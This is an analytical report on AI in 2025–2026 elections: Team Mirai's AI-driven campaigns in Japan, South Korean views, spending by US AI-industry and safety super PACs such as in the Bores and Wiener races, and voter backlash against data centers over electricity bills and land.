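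Team Mirai's *みらいを選ぼう*, a notice to voters for the July 2025 upper-house election, promised economic growth through AI and self-driving vehicles, and public services that people could use entirely by smartphone. It also promised tax cuts for families with children, lower social insurance premiums and full disclosure of political money. Voters could phone an AI version of Anno with questions. By the 2026 campaign the party was promoting government chatbots and self-driving buses, according to The Star's *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026).

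The party also used AI to write policy. Readers of the online version of Team Mirai's 2025 manifesto, *チームみらい 政策マニフェスト テーマ別解説版*, could discuss a proposal with an AI and work out a change to it. The party then decided which changes to accept. In a later system, Anno's social media posts sent people to an AI interviewer that answered their questions, asked about their experience and challenged their views. Other software sorted the replies for the party. *Debugging democracy* describes this approach, which Anno calls "broad listening".

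An AI interviewer can talk to thousands of people at once and, unlike a questionnaire, can follow up on an unclear answer. But the respondents are volunteers, probably younger and more interested in technology than most voters, so their views are a poor substitute for a representative poll. The party is also free to ignore those views.

In *The Untold Story of Japan's Election* (QOSHE, 2026), the political scientists Peter Chai and Charles Crabtree report worries that the party's chatbot, which ran on the American model Claude, would leak information abroad or let a foreign company influence Japanese policy. When the party released the chatbot's code, readers found a list of terms on which the chatbot would not give detailed answers. Critics took the list as evidence that the party was avoiding controversial subjects.

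### What won Team Mirai its votes

Japanese voters cast one ballot for a local candidate and another for a party. Team Mirai won all its seats on the party ballot. The official results come from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for 2025 and from its *衆議院議員総選挙・最高裁判所裁判官国民審査結果調* (2026) for the lower-house election on February 8, 2026.

| | Upper house, July 2025 | Lower house, February 2026 |
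|---|---|---|
| Party votes | 1,517,890 | 3,813,750 |
| Share of party votes | 2.56% | 6.66% |
| Votes for local candidates | 956,674 | 156,853 |
| Seats won | 1 | 11 |

Its party vote grew to two and a half times its earlier total in seven months, and 11 of its 14 candidates won seats. Votes for its local candidates fell, but the party ran in only six of the 289 districts in 2026, so the fall does not indicate lost support.

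The strongest explanation for Team Mirai's growth is its position on the consumption tax, which is 8% on food and 10% on most other goods. Prices were the public's main worry, and most parties proposed cutting the tax. In July 2025 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) rejected a cut, as Team Mirai did. By February 2026 the LDP's new leader, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, was offering to remove the tax on food for two years, which left Team Mirai as the only major party against any reduction. Team Mirai's program included AI at both elections, so AI alone doesn't explain the growth.

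Even Anno ranked AI below lowering social security premiums, which workers pay out of their wages to fund pensions and health care. Days before the vote, he told Jiji Press that lowering premiums was his priority, and that he preferred it to a tax cut because it would ease the burden on future generations (*Team Mirai Prioritizes Lowering Social Security Premiums*, 2026).

A survey of voters supports the tax explanation. In *Voter Switching and Policy Preferences*, Yamamura and Todo (2026) analyzed 14,431 responses collected just after the election. They compared each party's voters with people who had not voted or named no party, adjusting for schooling, sex, attitudes to immigration and other traits. Opposition to a tax cut was linked to voting for Team Mirai about three times as strongly as to voting for the LDP.

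More educated people were also more likely to vote for Team Mirai. Each extra year of schooling multiplied the odds of voting for it by about 1.17 (e<sup>0.154</sup>, where 0.154 is the coefficient), and four extra years would multiply them by about 1.85. Educated voters may have worried more about Japan's debt, but they may also have liked a party of engineers. Yamamura and Todo cannot separate these explanations because they did not analyze attitudes to AI. Their sample also left out people over 70.

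Tax alone can't explain the result, though. According to Jiji Press' *25 Pct of Japanese Oppose Consumption Tax Cut* (2026), a quarter of the public opposed any cut, nearly four times Team Mirai's share of the vote. Most opponents of a cut who voted must therefore have chosen a party that disagreed with them. Some voters may have been looking for something new. Team Mirai won 11.4% of voters who backed no party, according to Jiji Press' *25 Pct of Nonpartisan Voters Back LDP in Proportional Representation* (2026). Anno's year in politics and his seat in parliament had also made the party better known.

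Observers disagreed about why Team Mirai won seats. Chai and Crabtree note that Japanese media often credited the party's tax position and modern language, while South Korean media emphasized technology and "digital democracy". The Blavatnik School of Government's *A confidence vote that reshaped Japanese politics* credits the tax position and a constructive tone. AI probably gave the party an identity and helped it win its first seat, but the tax position better explains the next 11.

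### Why growth suited both countries

Both countries are running short of workers. If the workforce shrinks by 1% a year, each remaining worker must produce about 1% more each year to keep the economy the same size. Politicians can therefore present automation as help, while a French or American audience might see it as a threat to jobs. Kim, an AI policy researcher at a South Korean public agency, presents AI as a key tool against low growth, falling birth rates and aging (Kim, 2025).

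South Korea also had reason to fear falling behind. Jang counts 40 notable AI models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and one from South Korea, where private investment in AI was about an eightieth of the American total. The National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the government's action plan, calls AI a key means of returning to growth and points to the American and Chinese AI plans of July 2025. The country's large chip industry would gain from AI investment almost anywhere, and South Korean governments have long chosen industries to support.

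Votes in Japan fit the theory less well, because the places that most needed AI to replace missing workers were not necessarily the most willing to vote for it. Team Mirai won about 13% of party votes in Tokyo, where it came third, but about 4% in Akita, the prefecture with the largest share of old people.

Polls suggest that fear of AI was weak in South Korea. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries, the Pew Research Center found that 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest share in the survey, compared with 50% of Americans. Jang reports that 51.8% of South Korean workers had used generative AI for their jobs, about twice the American share, though Jang also estimates that AI could automate the jobs of 9.8% of workers.

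The Japanese evidence is more mixed. Chai and Crabtree cite an Ipsos survey of 30 countries in which Japan ranked second lowest, just above the United States, in trust that the government can regulate AI responsibly. But people who distrust the government's ability to regulate AI don't necessarily fear the technology, and Team Mirai's promise of better-run government may even have appealed to some of them.

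Job loss has since entered the South Korean debate. In January 2026 Hyundai Motor's union said it would not accept a single humanoid robot in the company's factories without an agreement. Lee answered that workers could not stop the change and would have to adapt to it. AI safety is part of his official program, along with infrastructure, education and digital government, but it has not become a major dispute between the parties.

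In Japan there is little sign that either subject has become an election issue. In April 2026 Anno said Team Mirai would consider joining the government if the LDP asked, according to Jiji Press' *Team Mirai to Mull Joining Govt if Requested* (2026). At its convention that summer, the party decided to limit its candidates in the 2027 local elections and build a record by proposing bills with other parties, according to Adnkronos' *Team Mirai Faces Challenge of How to Confront Takaichi Govt* (2026).

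## 2025 and 2026: campaign money from the AI industry and its critics

Unlike in South Korea and Japan, where candidates chose to campaign on AI, in the United States donors brought it into congressional races. Few American voters were choosing candidates on the issue. A Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). AI super PACs nevertheless spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

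### Fairshake and the logic of deterrence

The AI donors copied the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, put about $200 million into the 2024 elections and supported friendly candidates in both parties. A major bill on stablecoins, digital tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar, then became law (CNBC, *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections*, 2026). Fairshake also attacked opponents. When Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, lost his seat in 2024, it announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, 2026).

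Attacking one lawmaker can be a cheap way to influence many. Suppose 50 lawmakers are thinking about sponsoring AI bills. Spending $8 million against each of them would cost a group $400 million, but it would need to spend only $8 million if attacking one persuaded the other 49 to drop their bills. For this to work, the other 49 have to believe that the attack hurt its target and that the group would do it again.

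Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that AI groups on both sides were partly sending signals to politicians. The industry-backed side warned that it would target anyone who pushed for regulation without its input, and the safety side promised to support those who did.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the main industry-backed network, started in August 2025 and shares a strategist with Fairshake, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the network's filings. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. These donations made up $75 million of the $80.8 million the network's super PACs reported raising. The money came from OpenAI's president and investors rather than the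 company itself, though journalists often called the network OpenAI's super PAC.

The network has one super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. A nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns. In October 2026 a fourth group, Building the Future, began running advertisements for candidates who favored data centers.

Leading the Future says it wants a national regulatory framework for AI, a phrase that NOTUS calls an industry euphemism for blocking state laws. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads the network, told CNBC that it did not oppose state laws as such, and pointed to its support for New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI developers to publish their safeguards and report safety incidents. The network began supporting that law only after the governor had weakened it.

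### Public First and Anthropic's $20 million

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead the largest safety network. The nonprofit Public First Action is at its center. Its Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, and its Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Anthropic, an AI company that competes with OpenAI, announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines".

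Anthropic's gift was for educating the public about AI policy, and the nonprofit could not spend it on elections. Such a condition may have little effect if a nonprofit has other donors, because it can pay for education with the restricted gift and use the rest of its money for campaigns. By the end of September 2026, Public First Action had provided about $15.4 million of the $20.7 million raised by the network's Democratic arm, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* lists about $7.9 million from Public First Action out of the $8.4 million raised by the Republican arm. The filings do not identify the original donors of the money Public First Action provided.

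Anthropic's staff also gave the network's super PACs about $3.2 million under their own names, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Much of the known money for stronger regulation therefore also came from the AI industry. Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would help its own business.

The two networks disagree less than their spending suggests. Both support some safeguards, including protection for children online. Carson told CNBC that preempting state laws would be acceptable if Congress passed comprehensive rules.

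### Money pledged, raised and spent

Reports on Leading the Future gave very different totals in 2026, partly because some counted money that donors had only promised. In March it planned to spend $125 million, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), it announced a month later that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, while its lead super PAC's first-quarter filing showed $25 million.

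| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Announced by the network | More than $140 million raised by April 2026 | $80 million raised by the end of June 2026 |
| Raised, according to super PAC filings | $80.8 million | About $29 million by its two party arms, mostly from its nonprofit |
| Spent for or against candidates | $37.6 million | About $26 million |

Leading the Future announced almost $60 million more than its filings show. The difference could include gifts to its nonprofit, which are not public, and pledges that donors never paid. Public First's plans also shrank. In July Carson expected to spend in 50 to 60 races, but filings by the network's super PACs list only 14.

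Transfers between committees can also inflate totals. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Leading the Future moved $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission in the second quarter. Adding up every committee's receipts would count that $20 million twice. The most reliable figure is for independent expenditures, the money a group reports spending for or against a particular candidate. Transformer's database separates these from transfers and employees' donations, according to its *About This Tracker*.

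The federal figures for independent expenditures don't include the nonprofits' issue campaigns or spending on state races. A super PAC backed by Meta, the owner of Facebook, spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas alone, according to The Texas Tribune.

### Why the advertisements seldom mentioned AI

Before the Texas primary in March 2026, an advertisement paid for by American Mission introduced the Republican congressional candidate Chris Gober as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". It did not mention AI. The closest it came was a line about investing in Texas technology to "defeat China". Fortune (2026) reported that AI and crypto groups tried to influence Democratic primaries in Illinois that month with promises to fight Trump's administration.

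AI companies' unpopularity is an obvious reason for leaving AI out of advertisements, but it cannot be the only one, because safety groups, whose position was popular, often left it out too. In an NBC News poll that month, 57% of voters said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. The Texas Tribune found that most advertisements by AI super PACs on either side did not explicitly mention AI. Groups trying to win a primary choose the message most likely to persuade its voters, and for Texas Republicans that was loyalty to Trump.

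The advertisements could still influence lawmakers, because candidates usually know who is spending money on them even when voters do not. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Tribune that lawmakers would probably listen to the industry and might be afraid of angering it. Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas, thought the groups were simply trying to elect people who already agreed with them.

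### Alex Bores in New York's 12th district

The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a safe congressional seat in Manhattan. In November, Leading the Future promised to stop him, and on December 10 its Democratic arm reported its first spending against him, $118,350, according to Transformer. One early advertisement warned that AI laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules".

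Public First's Democratic arm entered a New York congressional race in February with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The candidate's supporters soon outspent his opponents.

| 2026 | Spent against Bores | Spent for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | $1.1 million | $450,000 |
| Early June | $4.2 million | $5.5 million |
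| Final total | $8.2 million | About $19 million |

Jobs and Democracy PAC accounted for $15 million of the support, and a super PAC started by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen accounted for another $3.3 million. Some OpenAI employees had given Bores' campaign a total of $57,500 by early June, according to Transformer, while their company's president was helping to pay for the attacks.

Bores lost on June 23, finishing second of five candidates behind Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won with 39%. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and unlike Bores he supported a moratorium on data centers. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". In October he called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).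 Leading the Future had spent more than a fifth of its candidate money on the race.

Supporters of regulation argue that the attack backfired. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI rules, said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and came within a few thousand votes of winning, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. The attack did bring him attention and donors. But $19 million of advertising in his favor could have raised his support even without a backlash, and little-known candidates often gain as a campaign goes on.

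The industry's case is also weak, because Lasher might have won without Leading the Future's help. He was the favorite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to support him.

Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because the safety movement had shown how much money it could raise, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Kovacevich was unconvinced, saying that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed". Leading the Future had got the result it spent money to achieve, but its election-night statement did not mention Bores. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, thought it was reasonable to argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores, since Lasher might prove worse for the industry.

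The campaign against Bores probably failed as a warning to other lawmakers, who could see that he had attracted more than twice as much money in support as in attacks. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to run another negative campaign on that scale, and it did not run one. Virtually all the money it spent against candidates in the 2026 elections went against Bores.

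### What a win rate measures

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, CNBC found. Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost in Illinois, and the other two were still waiting for their elections. In the spring, the network had claimed victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois and said these wins had allowed it to expand, Fox News reported.

This record is about what one would expect from a group that had no influence but picked likely winners. If each of the 28 candidates had a 90% chance of winning without help, the expected number of wins would be 28 × 0.9, or about 25. Leaving out the two undecided races, the expected number is about 23. If the races were independent of one another, the chance of at least 25 wins in 26 would then be:

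26 × 0.9<sup>25</sup> × 0.1 + 0.9<sup>26</sup> ≈ 0.25

So a group with no effect would do this well about one time in four. The 90% is an assumption, but AI super PACs mostly supported incumbents, who usually win. They also picked candidates who were already ahead. In one Texas primary, American Mission stayed out of the first round, in which Tom Sell received 40% of the vote, more than twice any rival's share. It then spent about $579,000 supporting him in the opening weeks of the runoff.

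Money may have mattered more in crowded primaries without an incumbent. In Gober's race, American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising on his behalf. But in a tally of wins, a race like his counts the same as one the candidate would have won anyway.

The safety side's record has the same weakness. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races by July, and all except Bores had won (91%).

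A super PAC can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who do not need them. In 2026, according to White, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Its overall win rate was also 91%, but its rate in competitive races was 56%. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side. Sherrod Brown, whose 2024 defeat Fairshake had claimed credit for, returned to the Senate even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him.

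### Leading the Future loses donors

Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026. At the end of September it emerged that Brockman had withdrawn a further $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees, Hashim and Irwin report. A spokesman for Ron Conway, a Democratic donor, said Conway regretted his $500,000 donation. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

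New safety groups also appeared. Guardrails Alliance, founded by Democratic organizers and partly funded by technology workers, spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending. As recently as July, Axios had described the safety groups as far behind the industry in fundraising.

Hashim and Irwin argue that Leading the Future misjudged voters, who wanted regulation, and underestimated how much it would anger AI companies' staff. They also blame it for partisan moves that alienated some of its donors. The group still had more than $20 million in the autumn, so a lack of money does not explain why it held back then.

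Both sides spent far more on primaries than on the general election. The two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores by the count in Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance observers told him the groups had realized how unpopular AI was. Another possible reason is that backing a candidate who is sure to win is a more reliable way for a donor to gain influence in the next Congress.

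Neither theory easily explains some of the choices. Leading the Future spent $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

The spending also became more partisan. By late October, industry-backed groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Fairshake's model depended on having allies in both parties, and this was becoming harder for the AI industry.

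### The general election

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Among competitive races, it spent the most on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts".

Public First had reason to be careful with that argument, because it had supported Republicans too. In the closest races, most Republicans funded by either camp lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. If they lost whichever side supported them, the national swing to the Democrats is a simpler explanation than their donors' positions on AI.

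Leading the Future described its goal differently. In July its spokesman Jesse Hunt told Axios that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By this standard, a win in a safe seat counts as a success if the new member votes as the donors hope, even if their money didn't change the outcome of the race.

### Scott Wiener in San Francisco

The safety groups won their clearest victory in San Francisco, where state senator Scott Wiener ran for the House seat of retiring former speaker Nancy Pelosi. Wiener had written the California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 and the state's 2025 law on frontier models. In October, Public First Action put another $3 million behind him, which may have been more than his opponent's campaign had raised in total, as Zhou (2026) reports in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*.

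Wiener beat Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*. Both were Democrats, so the national swing cannot explain the result. But Wiener had at least $18 million in spending behind him, compared with $5 million for Chan. Zhou and Gilman (2026), in *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, also credit his experience and early start. His victory is therefore weak evidence that voters chose him for his AI laws.

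Wiener's race is better evidence about deterrence, because he was at least as prominent a target as Bores, yet Leading the Future made no comparable effort to defeat him. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate seat after criticizing AI super PACs in his campaign, Axios reports. The White House had earlier pressed him to drop a bill on AI transparency.

The threat may still have deterred other politicians. Those who drop an AI bill for fear of an expensive attack rarely say so, so the known examples are mostly people who were not deterred. Carson said in July that he was seeing more AI bills and more discussion of them in Congress, but he linked this to concern about powerful new models as well as to the campaigns.

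## 2025 and 2026: data centers and electricity bills

AI super PACs left AI out of most of their advertisements in 2026, but candidates in both parties attacked data centers. Many voters had never used a frontier model at work or seen a deepfake of a politician, but they could see windowless buildings going up on nearby farmland and their electricity bills rising. Seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their community, according to a Gallup survey cited in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). On November 3, 2026, opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. It is less clear whether voters objected to AI itself or to the large buildings.

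### How a data center can raise household bills

The largest AI data centers use as much electricity as a big city. A utility that serves one may have to pay for new power plants and lines, and it recovers the money through its rates. State regulators decide how to divide the cost among households, businesses and large users, often according to how much each group uses when demand is highest.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $500 million a year and divides them among customers by their share of peak demand. Households account for half of the 1,000-megawatt peak, so they pay $250 million. A data center then adds 500 megawatts, which reduces the households' share to a third. If the new plants and lines cost $400 million a year, households pay a third of $900 million, or $300 million, which is $50 million more for the same electricity. If the utility has spare capacity and needs only $100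 million a year of new equipment, they pay a third of $600 million, or $200 million, and save $50 million. With this method, household bills rise only if the data center costs more per megawatt to serve than existing customers did.

Households and other customers also risk paying for unneeded power plants if their utility builds them for a data center that never opens.

Bills can rise before anyone builds a power plant. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand is high. Every plant it selects in an area gets the same price, including plants that are decades old. When expected demand grows faster than supply, PJM has to accept more expensive offers, and it then pays the higher price to every plant it selects in that area.

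In most of the region, this price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year. The total cost went from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion, and PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of it to existing and expected data centers. A household that uses 3 kilowatts (0.003 megawatts) at the peak would have gone from costing its supplier about $32 a year in capacity payments to about $296:

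0.003 × $270 × 365 ≈ $296

The difference is about $22 a month. In June 2025, typical household bills in New Jersey rose 17% to 20%, mainly because of the auction. The next two auctions ended at a price cap of around $330, which PJM had agreed to after Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed a complaint.

The industry replies that data centers pay for the power they use and spread the fixed costs of the grid over more electricity. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle partly supported this, finding that states where electricity use grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. Storm damage, gas prices and the replacement of old lines also pushed up bills. But in those years the grid had more room for new customers, and PJM's capacity price had not yet jumped. Virginia's legislative research staff concluded in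 2024 that data centers were paying their full share of costs, but that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040.

Regulators can make large users pay more. In November 2025, Virginia's regulators created a separate rate class for customers that need at least 25 megawatts. From 2027, these customers must pay for most of the grid capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it. Such rules protect households from paying for unused lines, but they cannot stop a data center in one state from raising the capacity price in a neighboring state.

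### The November 2025 elections

Virginia and New Jersey elected governors that same month. In Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, the Democrat Abigail Spanberger said the centers should pay their fair share of energy costs, and won by 15 points. In New Jersey, the Democrat Mikie Sherrill promised to declare a state of emergency over utility costs and freeze rates, and won by 14. Democrats could expect to do well that year because Trump was unpopular, and Sherrill offered relief from high bills regardless of their cause.

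Georgia's Public Service Commission election was a clearer test of how voters respond to power bills, because the commission sets rates for the state's largest utility and bills were nearly the only issue. After a series of rate increases, two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, beat Republican commissioners with more than 60% of the vote. No Democrat had won a statewide race for state office in Georgia since 2006. But turnout was low, and heavily Democratic Atlanta was electing a mayor the same day.

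The result did not slow construction. In December, before the two winners took office, the commission allowed Georgia Power to add about 10,000 megawatts of capacity, most of it for data centers.

### Opposition spreads

Elliott (2026) recounts in *The GOP'S Data Center Panic* that until then, governors in both parties had mostly competed for data centers with tax breaks and promises of infrastructure. Five technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centers in 2026, and developers looked for land deeper in the countryside. There they met conservative ranchers and left-leaning environmental groups who shared a concern about water and farmland, according to Levy (2026) in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm*.

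In December 2025, Sanders called for a national moratorium on new AI data centers. In 2026, he and Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to stop their construction until Congress passed safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment. Sanders argued that a pause would give democracy time to catch up with the technology, so his aim was partly to slow AI itself. The bill had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

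New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year ban on large data centers. OToole (2026) reports in *AI data center fights spread from counties to campaign trail* that 13 South Carolina counties enacted data center moratoriums between January and September, six of them in September. Counties often use moratoriums to gain time to write zoning rules, so not all of these decisions amounted to permanent opposition.

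### The 41 local contests of November 3, 2026

Local data center measures were on the ballot in ten states, with 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticized data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The table uses the count from Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, as reported in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026).

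| Type of measure | Number | Voters' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, such as a ban on large data centers | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Voter approval, zoning rules or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement against data centers | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement in favor | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezoning or permission for a particular site | 5 | Rejected |
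| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Rejected |
| Extra review of industrial projects (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Rejected |

Harwood was the only place where the side favoring development won. The Harwood measure would have required extra review of industrial developments in general, so a voter could have rejected it to keep other firms in town without having a view on data centers.

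Other reports give different totals, mostly because they count different things. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) adds six votes from earlier in the year, all of which opponents won. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) counts towns, and some places voted on more than one measure. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Redbud Consulting, 2026) includes a measure only if the question is about data centers, which could exclude broad ones such as Harwood's. The sources also disagree on what counts as a full ban. Trapnell lists five in Ohio, while Bonatesta lists three and classes bans with narrow exceptions as partial.

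Wilmington, a small city in southwestern Ohio, accounted for four of the 13 rejected measures. The city had rezoned four parcels from rural residential to light industrial use for a proposed $6 billion data center. To force a referendum, opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures, or 35% of the roughly 3,200 votes cast in the city in the last election for governor. They submitted 1,529 signatures on March 20, Ballotpedia reports.

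In November residents voted on each parcel separately and rejected all four changes. The votes kept the land residential but did not ban data centers elsewhere in Wilmington, and the question was not about residents' opinions of AI.

The 41 contests are not representative of American towns. Where a vote requires a petition, opponents must be numerous and organized enough to collect the signatures, and towns that welcome a data center usually don't vote on it. More than half of the contests were in a single state. But broader polls also show opposition. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of voters told NBC News on Election Day that they opposed data centers in their communities.

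### "Data Center Darline" in South Carolina

Annie Andrews, a doctor and the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in South Carolina, built much of her campaign on a nickname for the Republican incumbent, Darline Graham. On the website Data Center Darline (2026), her campaign quoted Graham saying "I just said I'm for data centers". The campaign accused Graham of backing nearly $70 billion in tax breaks for data centers while families faced higher electricity and water bills, and noted that a pro-AI super PAC had spent more than $1.1 million to elect her. Leading the Future went on to spend more on Graham than on anyone else in a competitive race.

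In the last week of October, Andrews called for a moratorium on data centers, according to ABC Columbia's *U.S. Senate Democratic Nominee Dr. Annie Andrews calls for data center moratorium* (2026). Residents of Spartanburg had gone to court over a nearly $3 billion project, saying they had been denied a meaningful public review.

Andrews won a seat that few people had expected Democrats to take. Newsweek reports that her advertisements also portrayed Graham as a puppet of Trump who neglected living costs. Both complaints were helping Democrats in states where data centers were a minor issue. The nickname may have helped Andrews most by linking prices, corporate money and Trump in three words.

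### Governors in Texas, Georgia and Ohio

Democrats took the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio from Republicans, and all three winners had promised moratoriums on new data centers, according to Mansoor. Texas was the only one of the three where a sitting governor, Greg Abbott, was running. In August he had ordered regulators to make sure data centers were not raising Texans' electricity bills. He also promised to end a state tax break worth more than $1 billion a year. He lost to Gina Hinojosa.

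Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Shapiro, like Abbott, became more skeptical of data centers before the election, and that he won another term in Pennsylvania. Abbott may have changed too late to be believed, but the two governors' similar moves and opposite results suggest that their party mattered more.

The Associated Press' *AI data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, called his pledge to fight data centers critical to his victory. He said ranchers everywhere feared for their water. Winning candidates tend to credit their own message, but Tucker's office deals with farming, and his voters had a more direct interest in water than most.

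The new governors may struggle to lower bills. A moratorium reduces future demand for electricity but does not remove the cost of plants and lines that customers are already paying for. In Georgia, an elected commission, not the governor, sets the rates.

### Attacks from both parties

In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and accused him in an advertisement of giving $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Husted had sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which was meant to stop households and small businesses from paying for grid upgrades that data centers required. It failed to pass, and Husted lost. In Pennsylvania, Paige Cognetti challenged Representative Rob Bresnahan, who also lost. She told voters that big companies had taken what they wanted from the region before and "left us with their mess". She demanded that companies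 either leave or pay their own way, accept no tax breaks and hire local union labor. She did not propose a ban, according to Levy (2026), in *Democrat's TV ad targets data centers in drive to oust Republican*.

Republicans used the attack too. By September both parties had spent millions of dollars on advertisements against data centers, according to NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). In North Carolina, a mailer from No Going Back PAC attacked Jamie Ager, a Democratic candidate for the House, over data centers. The PAC grew out of MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports Trump. Raw Story's *Trump operatives caught torching his 'Golden Goose' in misleading attack mailer* (2026) notes that Trump had spent months promoting the same industry. The use of the attack by his own political operation is strong evidence that it appealed to voters.

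Estimates of the advertising vary widely. The tracking firm AdImpact had found $7.6 million of television spending related to data centers by early September, according to MediaPost's *Politicians Ramp Up Ad Spend Against Candidates Supporting Data Centers* (2026). After the election, Newsweek put the Democratic side's spending alone at $140 million, and ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) referred to hundreds of millions of dollars of advertisements featuring data centers. Campaigns do most of their advertising in the last two months, which explains part of the increase. The larger totals may also include advertisements that mention data centers only in passing.

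Newsweek found that lawmakers with the most favorable records on AI were the most likely to lose. Of the 15 House Republicans whose defeats were known the next day, 13 were "boosters" on its scorecard. But Republicans generally leaned toward supporting data centers, and the party had a bad year. Newsweek does not give the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, which would make the figure more meaningful.

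### A vote against a building or against AI

Much of the opposition to data centers resembles what any large industrial project might face. Residents complained about water use, land use, and noise from cooling systems and generators. A new rule in Grove City, Ohio, requires voter approval for any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day, so it would also apply to a large factory.

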